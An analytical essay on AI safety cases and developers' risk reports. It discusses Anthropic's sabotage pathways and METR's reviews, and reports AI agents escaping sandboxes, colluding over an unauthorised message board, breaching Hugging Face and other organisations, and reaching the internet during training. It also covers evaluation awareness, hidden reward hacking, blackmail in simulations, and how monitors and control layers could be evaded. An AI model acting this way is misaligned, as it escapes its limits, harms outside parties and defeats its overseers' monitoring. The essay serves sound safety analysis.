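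Someone also has to decide what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues limit their method to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with slightly wrong goals is a hazard only once the damage reaches billions, or only if the model is also scheming. Developers could at least write down what they leave out. The review *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* proposes that Anthropic add a "Risks Not Considered" section to its risk reports.

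### Do safety cases distort the evidence?

Some researchers object to the whole approach. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case encourages researchers to look for reasons why a model is safe. He thinks this is especially harmful at AI companies, because a company would probably carry on even without a good case, and its staff would be under pressure to make the company look good.

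He would rather have companies publish risk reports that collect the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' opinions and risks that nobody can rule out. The reports would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Outside experts without a financial interest would review each report and check what the company had removed before publication.

Greenblatt considers a good counterargument. Evidence about advanced AI is likely to be thin, and companies can avoid looking for bad news. Thin evidence may seem reassuring if the public expects only a report of the risks, but if the public expects a safety case, it means the company has failed to show that its model is safe. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on the developer, but he expects that companies would just write bad safety cases and that pointing out the flaws would not be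 enough to make anyone act.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided. Feakins and colleagues say a proper safety case brings together evidence about risk throughout development. They also claim that Greenblatt does not consider safety cases useful, but this overstates his view. He thinks developers should plausibly write one and include it in the risk report, where others can criticise it.

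Their reply is right about how safety cases should work, but it does not address his point about incentives. The Nimrod safety case came from an industry with established methods, yet Haddon-Cave still found "prior assumptions of safety" and documents that went unused. Length is another problem. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* reports that offshore safety cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages, and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. An AI company that writes a case only for its own managers, with no regulator to convince, has even less reason to be honest about the weak points.

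Clymer and colleagues suggest reviewing a "risk case", which argues that the model is dangerous, alongside the safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, which their inventors meant as a replacement for safety cases. But that rejection is not a good reason to avoid using both. A separate team assigned to find the strongest argument against release would address much of Greenblatt's worry about one-sided reasoning, provided its members' bonuses did not depend on the release.

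Experts also disagree about how much effort to put into safety cases. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* reports that some experts would put transparency first, and that comprehensive cases are unlikely for at least four years. Until then, developers will have to make release decisions with partial cases, which are more useful if they state which hazards they leave out and how much of the total risk is set aside for those hazards.

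## Anthropic's risk reports and their lists of pathways

In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a 60-page argument about nine ways one of its models might help cause a catastrophe. Its lead author says in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) that it took six months and information from hundreds of people. It is another partial case, because it covers sabotage by the model but not misuse by people. However, it concerns a real model, and outsiders checked the argument.

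Anthropic now reports on several kinds of risk every few months. Listing the pathways has made its reasoning much easier to criticise. Reviewers have found that one doubtful assumption affects every pathway on the 2025 list, and in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed incidents that the list did not cover.

### Three arguments against sabotage

In 2024, Anthropic sketched three arguments that sabotage won't happen, for a hypothetical developer whose model might be capable of it. The model might damage the developer's work over many separate tasks, behave well in tests and differently afterwards, or mislead the people and programs that check it. Each argument needs its own assumptions.

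One sketch depends on reading the model's internal activity. Researchers look for patterns that correspond to ideas such as deception and stop the model when a worrying one appears. They never use these patterns in training, because the model might learn to suppress them. The argument works only if harmful reasoning reliably produces recognisable patterns that harmless reasoning rarely produces. Anthropic points out that the pattern for intending harm could also appear when the model is writing about a villain such as Voldemort.

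Another sketch accepts that the model may be hostile and tries to limit the harm it could do anyway.

The remaining sketch is about whether training rewards deception. Researchers give the model a private notepad that has no effect on its rewards, and adjust the model until it deceives 10% to 90% of the time. They then compare the rewards for deceptive and honest answers, and check whether deception becomes rarer with further training. If honest answers earn higher rewards and deception declines, this training probably didn't make the model deceptive. The argument assumes that the model wasn't deceptive beforehand and that the notepad is a fair guide to its reasoning. It covers only models that check other models and have had a fairly simple kind of training.

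Anthropic thought that none of the sketches fully dealt with sabotage and expected a real case to combine them. Combining them makes sense because their assumptions differ; for example, the argument about rewards would be unaffected if the internal patterns turned out to be unreliable. But that argument addresses only one of the three kinds of sabotage, so the sketches overlap less than they appear to.

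### The nine pathways

The 2025 report concerned Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when work on the report began. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". Each of the nine pathways is an earlier failure that could make a catastrophe more likely, such as bad safety research that leads the company to trust a dangerous successor.

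For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how many harmful actions the model would need to take and how complex they would be. It then rated the reasons for thinking that the pathway was unlikely:

| Pathway | Actions needed | Lack of dangerous goals | Monitoring | Other moderate or strong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do safety research badly on purpose | Many, simple | Strong | Weak | People still do much of the work |
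| Sabotage a few important safety projects | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| Hide weaknesses in code for later models to use | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate | Ordinary security |
| Corrupt the training data of later models | Some, fairly complex | Strong | Moderate | None |
| Leak the company's secrets | Few, simple | Moderate | Weak | None |
| Copy itself to outside servers and operate there | Few, complex | Moderate | Strong | Security, limited ability, limited stakes |
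| Run an unauthorised copy inside the company | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak | Limited ability |
| Sabotage research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate | Limited use there |
| Influence decisions in major governments | Many, fairly complex | Strong | Moderate | Limited use there |

The number of actions matters because a few detected attempts would be enough for Anthropic to restrict the model. Suppose monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. A plan that needs 100 harmful actions then has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of being detected at least once, compared with 5% for a plan that needs one. Complex actions also give some protection, because an unreliable model is likely to make a visible mistake.

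Leaking secrets takes only a few simple actions, and Anthropic considered it the least well defended of the nine pathways. It also has the weakest connection to catastrophe. Anthropic includes it on the assumption that the company makes AI safer overall, so damaging the company makes the world more dangerous. A reader who doubts this assumption could reasonably drop the pathway from the list.

Some of the arguments behind the ratings are less reassuring than the ratings themselves. Anthropic thought that a model deliberately doing bad safety research was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. Tripling that time would still be a serious delay if a more dangerous model were due in a few months.

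Anthropic hoped the nine pathways were representative enough that a strong case against each would give fairly high confidence overall, but it did not claim the list was complete. It argued that the same evidence would count against any other severe form of sabotage. This is a better answer to the "everything else" problem than monitoring alone, but it depends heavily on the evidence that all the pathways share.

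### What Anthropic claimed about the model

Anthropic's three general claims about Opus 4 were that it was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide what it was doing during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

The model often made clear errors in work that needed more than tens of minutes of independent action, and it still occasionally got two- or three-digit arithmetic wrong. Anthropic doubted that the model was faking this unreliability, because the company had trained it hard to be reliable and earlier models had similar faults. A model seeking opportunities for sabotage would also have had reason to look competent, so that people would trust it with more.

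Some of the evidence that Opus 4 could not hide its actions came from tests in which researchers asked it to be secretive. In one, SHADE-Arena, it had to complete both an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. In another, it had to do machine learning research badly without being caught, and its work was generally either obviously sabotaged or good enough to be useful. Anthropic admitted that more effort by the testers might have produced noticeably better performance, which weakens the claim somewhat.

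The claim about goals had the most exceptions. In simulations, Opus 4 would alert outsiders to extreme wrongdoing, and Anthropic described its behaviour in simulated blackmail scenarios as concerning. The company also ran a small test for leaks, using 11 scenarios in which the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing at an imaginary AI developer. The model leaked nothing in 10 attempts at each scenario. If the 110 attempts were independent, a model with a 2% chance of leaking each time would produce this result about 11% of the time. The chance of a leak in ordinary work is presumably far lower, because these scenarios were fairly extreme, but one leak may be enough to do the damage.

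In Anthropic's table, the lack of dangerous goals is the only reason rated moderate or strong for all nine pathways. If the model did have dangerous goals, the case against every pathway would weaken at once, and only weak reasons would remain against leaks. A list of separate pathways can hide this kind of common-cause failure.

### What the reviewers disputed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the overall rating and with the conclusion on each of the nine pathways. Its main objections concern the claims about hidden actions and goals.

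METR argued that a model may not need to write down a simple thought, such as recognising that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*). Opus 4 could therefore have learned during training to behave well in tests without mentioning them in its reasoning. METR considered this unlikely for such a limited model, but said the possibility cast meaningful doubt on the tests of the model's goals. Those tests support the only reason that applies to every pathway, so this was the review's most important criticism.

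METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had decided that sabotaging safety projects and corrupting training data would be difficult. The difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought existing AI systems could conceivably do these things if Anthropic took none.

Another disagreement concerned reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the cheating it caught, which could have taught the model either to stop cheating or to hide it better. Anthropic found that the rate at which monitors flagged the model's written reasoning moved together with the rate at which they flagged the full record of its actions, and took this as a sign that the model was not learning to hide its cheating. METR replied that nobody knows how the two rates would move if the model were learning to hide it, so the comparison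 is weak evidence.

METR's questions also uncovered a mistake. Anthropic had said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses rewards for writing down bad intentions may simply stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's explanation that there had been "internal miscommunications" and counts the correction as a success for external review. A reviewer who saw only the finished report would probably have missed the mistake.

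In its review, METR could interview only one employee to check the company's answers, and it could not verify some of the company's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models. Anthropic could inspect the review for confidential information before publication, but it made no changes.

Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote a second review. Both reviews endorsed the rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviewers but published the report before settling every dispute. They called it a risk report because the term "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a limit fixed in advance. This approach is closer to Greenblatt's proposal than to the safety cases of other industries.

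### How long the argument lasts

Anthropic listed the conditions under which its argument would no longer apply, several of which would trigger a new assessment. For example, a new model would need one if its reasoning had improved by as much as leading models' reasoning did in about three months of early 2025, or if it failed less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests.

Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, and Anthropic noted that both showed signs of recognising tests. Three months of progress could therefore invalidate a document that took six months to write. Anthropic can shorten the work by reusing parts of the argument, but the parts about a model's goals are the hardest to reuse because even a little extra training can change those goals.

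In February 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy at the time required a full argument about misalignment once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had therefore promised to write these reports for all its leading models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is sensible when the threshold is hard to judge, because a wrong judgement matters less if the developer has already prepared as if the model had crossed it.

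Anthropic again rated the risk very low but not negligible, using eight pathways. METR (2026) agreed, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have this evidence. METR's main objection was again that the model might have recognised that the alignment tests were tests.

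### Four ratings and one decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.0, made risk reports a regular requirement from 24 February 2026. The company must publish one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that adds significant risk. Each report has to deal with at least four threats:

- A model helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
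- A model helps experts develop new weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19.
- A model that a company or government relies on heavily carries out sabotage.
- A model automates research so well that it fits two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

The first report under the new policy appeared that same month. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* questions Anthropic's use of a survey to judge how much its models speed up research, because METR's own work had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. It also objects that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, so a threshold based on full automation might be reached too late.

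The next report followed in August. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives its ratings:

| Threat | Rating in August 2026 | Change or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | No higher than low | Worse than before, after Anthropic found a gap in its safeguards |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low | Substantial uncertainty |
| Automated research | Low | Less confidence, because the best tests have become too easy |
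| Sabotage by the model | Low | Previously very low |

Although the ratings are similar, the reasons for doubt differ. For known weapons, the problem was a safeguard that wasn't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover its platforms for collecting human feedback between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Tests of how well the filters worked could not have revealed this, because the error was in where the company had switched them on.

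A model released between reports, such as Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, does not get its own risk report. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic considers a new public model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must explain how the model changes the analysis. It can do this in the system card, which is published with a model and describes its capabilities and tests.

Version 3.0 has no formula for turning the separate ratings into a decision. Anthropic's experts write an assessment of each threat and of the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Other employees look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They send their decision to the company's board and to its Long-Term Benefit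 Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

This leaves a lot to judgement. Even in 2025, with one type of risk and one main model, Anthropic could not agree on a probability or confidently rank the nine pathways. "Low" has no numerical value here, so nobody can add up the four ratings. The people who make the decision also run a company that earns money from releasing models.

The threats also affect one another. Once models do much of the research, they may also produce much of the evidence about their own safety, so Anthropic's policy calls for very high standards of evidence at that stage, in case the models have manipulated the results. A low rating for automated research therefore supports the low rating for sabotage, and if the first is wrong, the second may be too.

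There are some outside checks. The board and the trust must approve a report if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from its competitors. External review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has reached the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the report that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi notes that the trust did not request one for the August report and thinks it should next time. The mistake that METR found in 2025 is a good reason to agree with him.

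### The breaches of July 2026

In late July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The evaluations were supposed to be safe, and the organisations were not part of them. None of the nine pathways from 2025 describes such an event. Seven take place mainly within Anthropic or begin there, and the other two concern AI developers and governments that use the model.

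The omission is partly excusable because Anthropic was listing routes to catastrophe, and breaches of three organisations are serious but not catastrophic. But the same error could do much more damage with a more capable model or a more important victim.

The incidents also fit badly into the usual division between misuse and misalignment. They aren't misuse in the ordinary sense, because staff who run a test do not intend to harm anyone. Whether they are misalignment depends partly on whether the model had reason to realise that the target was real. A developer needs both to isolate the test properly and to train the model to stop when something looks wrong. A team doing a hazard and operability study might have found this pathway by asking what would happen if the isolation were missing.

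Cyber attack was not one of the policy's four threats either. The commentary on the August report says that cyber attack had no chapter, rating or threshold of its own, although it caused more of the changes in the report than anything else. The report therefore showed that cyber abilities were affecting several risks but gave no overall judgement of the risk from cyber attack.

The August report raised the rating for sabotage, but it covers events only up to 15 July, before Anthropic disclosed the breaches. The higher rating is therefore not clear evidence that the company has learned from the breaches. Better evidence would be a new entry for accidents during testing, with someone responsible for checking that each test is isolated. The next report is due by February 2027 under the schedule in version 3.0.

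Other developers have similar blind spots. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, under an earlier version of its policy, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice.

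### The commitment to pause

Version 3.0 also removed Anthropic's best-known promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the original policy, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic argues that the world's risk depends on every leading developer. If a careful company paused while its competitors continued, the least careful ones would determine how fast AI advances, and the paused company could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic therefore separated the measures it will take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, and now prefers to specify what a developer should have to demonstrate.

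Under the policy, Anthropic will still delay in two situations, both involving models that have reached the automated research threshold. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

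The policy contains no commitment to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which may well be the most likely scenario. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it could do that without a policy, and outsiders can't rely on it to do so. By July the policy was at version 3.4, the fourth revision in less than five months.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticises Anthropic for breaking a promise that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that when companies measure their risk against their competitors', standards can fall across the industry, since each company can point to the others as a reason not to stop.

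Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would do little to slow a determined competitor. But the old commitment to pause also gave the company a strong reason to finish its safeguards before it needed them. Anthropic counts this pressure as one of the earlier policy's successes and hopes to preserve it by publishing safety goals and grading its own progress. Missing one of these goals would cause the company some embarrassment, whereas under the old policy it would have had to stop building its next model.

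## The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents and the safety cases that followed

OpenAI's framework also had a rule about stopping development, and in August 2026 the company had to work out how to apply it. A month earlier, hundreds of its AI agents (models that use tools and carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI paused parts of its research several times that summer and autumn, and decided to require something like a safety case for its most advanced training runs.

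OpenAI's plan for severe harm sorted risks into categories, and the attack fell into several at once. One sentence of the plan described this kind of danger fairly well. But most of the plan's precautions applied to releasing a model or using it widely, and these agents were still in testing.

### How OpenAI sorts its risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it meets five criteria:

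- There is a plausible chain of causes from the model to the harm.
- Tests can measure the ability that would make the harm possible.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm would be new, in the sense that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with older tools, such as those of 2021.
- People would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to remedy it.

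Three "tracked categories" met the criteria: biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures models against its High and Critical thresholds in each. It also named five "research categories", which it wanted to understand better before tracking them, and suggested a response to each:

| Research category | What the model could do | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
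| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of harmful actions without a person directing it | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Do much worse in tests than in real use | Find tests that overcome this, or assume a cautious upper limit |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Make this a tracked category |
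| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers or sabotage its restrictions | Require a safety argument that holds up anyway, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create such a threat | Strengthen safeguards with advice from the US government |

The 2025 revision removed persuasion from the framework because OpenAI thought persuasion needed solutions across society and did not fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI still restricts political uses of its products under other rules. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* uses the term "orphan risks" for risks that developers' frameworks leave out.

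In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI set up a dedicated workstream to identify new categories of risk, which it called "unknown unknowns". The main text of the 2025 revision doesn't mention this workstream. Instead, OpenAI promises to review its tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant.

There are decent reasons for dropping the heading for unknown risks. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the revision aims to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most. Nobody can write a threat model or set a threshold for an unknown risk, so such a heading may do little except make the plan look complete. The research categories seem more useful, because each one names a half-understood risk and a next step.

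Keeping the workstream would have given someone the job of looking for new risks. A risk that researchers can't yet measure fails the second criterion, however serious it may be, and a review that begins when the company learns something significant may start only after an accident. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* had also praised the first version for its safety drills, which test how well the company copes with emergencies, but the main text of the 2025 version doesn't mention drills either. A small search team costs little, so OpenAI should probably have kept it. But its absence doesn't explain what happened in July, because OpenAI had already documented that danger.

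### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents took part in the test. They were supposedly isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack.

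METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring software worked, and that stealing the answers was less important. OpenAI also treats the attack as a case of misalignment. According to The Indian Express, the company said that the safeguards it later proposed for training would help prevent similar incidents. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own volition, but still treats the incident as a reason for concern.

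These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If training rewards high scores, information about the scoring is useful to an agent whether or not it has anything like wishes, so the agents could attack Hugging Face without being hostile to it.

The risk also depends on the number of agents. Suppose that each agent in a hypothetical test has a 0.1% chance of trying to escape. If 1,200 agents behave independently, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the agents can also exchange messages, one agent's escape may be enough to let all of them escape. A developer that studied agents one at a time could reasonably rate each as low risk and still be wrong about the risk from the group.

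### The assumptions that failed

The most obvious failed assumption was that the agents would stay inside their sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a program from everything else. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The agents' supposed isolation from one another also failed.

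OpenAI had also misjudged where the risk was. In August, it explained that it had focused its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The attack came from an evaluation, which was in neither group.

Evaluations can be more dangerous than ordinary use. Under the framework, testers should measure dangerous abilities with a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker would find a way around the refusals. This is sensible for finding out what a model can do, but it removes one safeguard during the test, so the others need to be stronger.

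The cybersecurity category covered the break-in, long-range autonomy covered the long series of actions without human direction, and undermining safeguards covered the escape. OpenAI had connected the first two. Its entry on cybersecurity described a common-cause failure when it warned that a model able to act autonomously and bypass sandboxing or monitoring might compromise the company's ability to track and reduce all its other risks.

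The framework's requirements did not match the warning. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it called for security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. A test does not clearly count as any kind of deployment. OpenAI could choose to cover a model during development if it forecast a severe risk, but break-ins like this one fall far short of its definition of severe harm.

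OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, had a similar gap. It explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It extends to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight.

The categories helped OpenAI foresee the danger, but nobody had acted on the warning by adding a precaution for tests. British officials made a similar mistake when they recorded the lessons of Exercise Cygnus but didn't finish acting on many of them. OpenAI could have checked for this gap simply by listing every stage of a model's life, including tests, and asking which safeguards applied to each risk at that stage.

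### The pauses in training

OpenAI stopped or restricted its work at least six times between July and September:

| What OpenAI stopped | What set it off | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model trained for long tasks (July) | Failures that existing tests had missed | OpenAI restored limited access after adding tests and monitoring |
| Research work in which models could run code or use tools to reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI assessed each piece of work before letting it resume |
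| Work on Astra that fell below a stricter security standard (from 7 August) | Signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Work could resume once it met the standard, but much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning for models intended for deployment (August) | The attack and the signs about Astra | It resumed after two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run (August) | The attack and the signs about Astra | OpenAI lifted the hold on 28 August |
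| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models (September) | An agent in training reached the internet on 20 September | The halt lasted 11 days |

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Astra was OpenAI's next leading model, and a different model had attacked Hugging Face.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the July case, which is a small example of a contingency action that worked. Limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure, and OpenAI wrote new tests for them before it gave anyone access again. The company takes this as support for releasing models gradually and learning from their use. That is reasonable when the early failures are minor, but the attack on Hugging Face shows that they may not be.

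Most details of the August pauses come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it had restarted the largest run and that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

Only the Critical threshold was strictly a trigger, because OpenAI had fixed it in advance. The framework said that if a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet worked out. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it in August. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI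 To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the attack.

OpenAI therefore had to set the new standard when the model that needed it already existed. It also let some Astra training and testing continue in environments that were secure enough. This may well be safer than a complete halt followed by a hurried restart, but it is less strict than the framework's wording, and OpenAI itself decided which work qualified.

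OpenAI reacted faster in September, when an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the training run. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reports that the company then extended the pause to training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

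Accounts of what caused the pause differ. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The figure of 11 days comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's account in November.

These pauses were expensive. The new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and OpenAI admits to significant costs and delays in its research. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company also acknowledges losing ground to competitors because of the September pause. OpenAI paused anyway, though it had no fixed rule for most of these cases. This is mildly encouraging, but the attack had also given the company a strong reason to be seen to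 act.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines cover only frontier reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

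On the technical side, according to the Indian Express, developers would improve alignment by checking training data by hand and with AI agents, and by adjusting the scoring to penalise attempts to cheat. They would also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if the rate passed set limits. The scoring software should not see the model's written reasoning, so that training puts no pressure on that reasoning.

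For containment, developers would use versions of the model from the training run to look for weaknesses in the sandbox. They would also keep records of the agents' actions that nobody, including the agents, can alter. For monitoring, they would accept many false alarms to miss very little, and a serious alert would call a staff member and automatically pause the run.

Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* outlines the other two parts, which cover how the company makes decisions and investigates incidents. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve a run. Staff would record their dissents and conduct pre-mortems. The company would set rules for escalating serious incidents, look for their root causes and publish its findings.

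The guidelines also call for the ability to pause a run and roll it back, which usually means returning to a saved earlier version of the model. Rollback helps if training has taught the model to cheat, but it can't undo harm the model has already done to others.

Developers would also have to give a complete account of the residual risk. Zvi worries about this "enumeration pattern" because such lists can easily be incomplete. He would count an attempt by a model as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. This seems right, because a prevented attempt does little harm and warns the developer before another one succeeds. He would also let the board and ordinary technical staff block a run. He thinks even the full list would not make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, though it would be far better than what developers had been doing.

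Under the guidelines, the people who accept the residual risk all work for OpenAI, but the victim in July was another company. Zvi quotes Sean Heelan, who objects that OpenAI seems to assume the training must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks the company should have to guarantee that it will not interfere with other businesses before it trains at all. Zvi would accept some interference if OpenAI could pay for all the damage and did so, but this would not help if the damage were catastrophic.

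### What a pre-mortem adds to a list of threats

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and write down how it happened. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique in 2007. The main difference from working through a list of threats is that people start with a whole failure and have to explain it, rather than taking each threat in turn and asking whether they have dealt with it.

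Suppose OpenAI's staff had begun the July test with the sentence "Our agents have attacked another company, and we learned about it a week later." They would have had to explain how the agents got out of the sandbox, why they left, and why nobody noticed. The last question would have led them to the weak monitoring of tests, which a specialist in cyber misuse might never have raised because it was not a cyber risk.

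A pre-mortem also makes it easier to disagree. Someone who doubts the plan does not have to oppose it openly, since everyone has been asked to imagine that it failed and explain why. A written dissent goes further by leaving a record. It will have the most effect if the people who approve the run have to answer it in writing, because otherwise they can file it without responding.

Staff who share assumptions will probably imagine the same failures, and people discount pessimistic stories about their own work, so outsiders should write some of the stories. Each story must then lead to a safeguard, a trigger or a named person who accepts the risk.

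### Four layers across three stages

OpenAI's November account extends the approach beyond training. The company relies on four layers of protection: the model's alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. It now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access. Once employees use a model for practical work, the model may have access to the internet and to the company's messages and code. OpenAI then relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system, as it does when the public gets access. This closes the main gap in the 2025 framework, because every stage now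 has its own protection, including tests.

The layers are not independent, though. Monitors work better when a model writes down what it intends to do, so a deceptive model would weaken both alignment and monitoring. A model that is very good at hacking threatens the sandbox and possibly the monitors. OpenAI uses its strongest models to search for security flaws in the sandbox, and a model that was sandbagging could find one and not report it.

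OpenAI reports in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, that its testing agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI found these routes before a model in training used them, but three kinds of escape from a hardened system suggest that there may be more.

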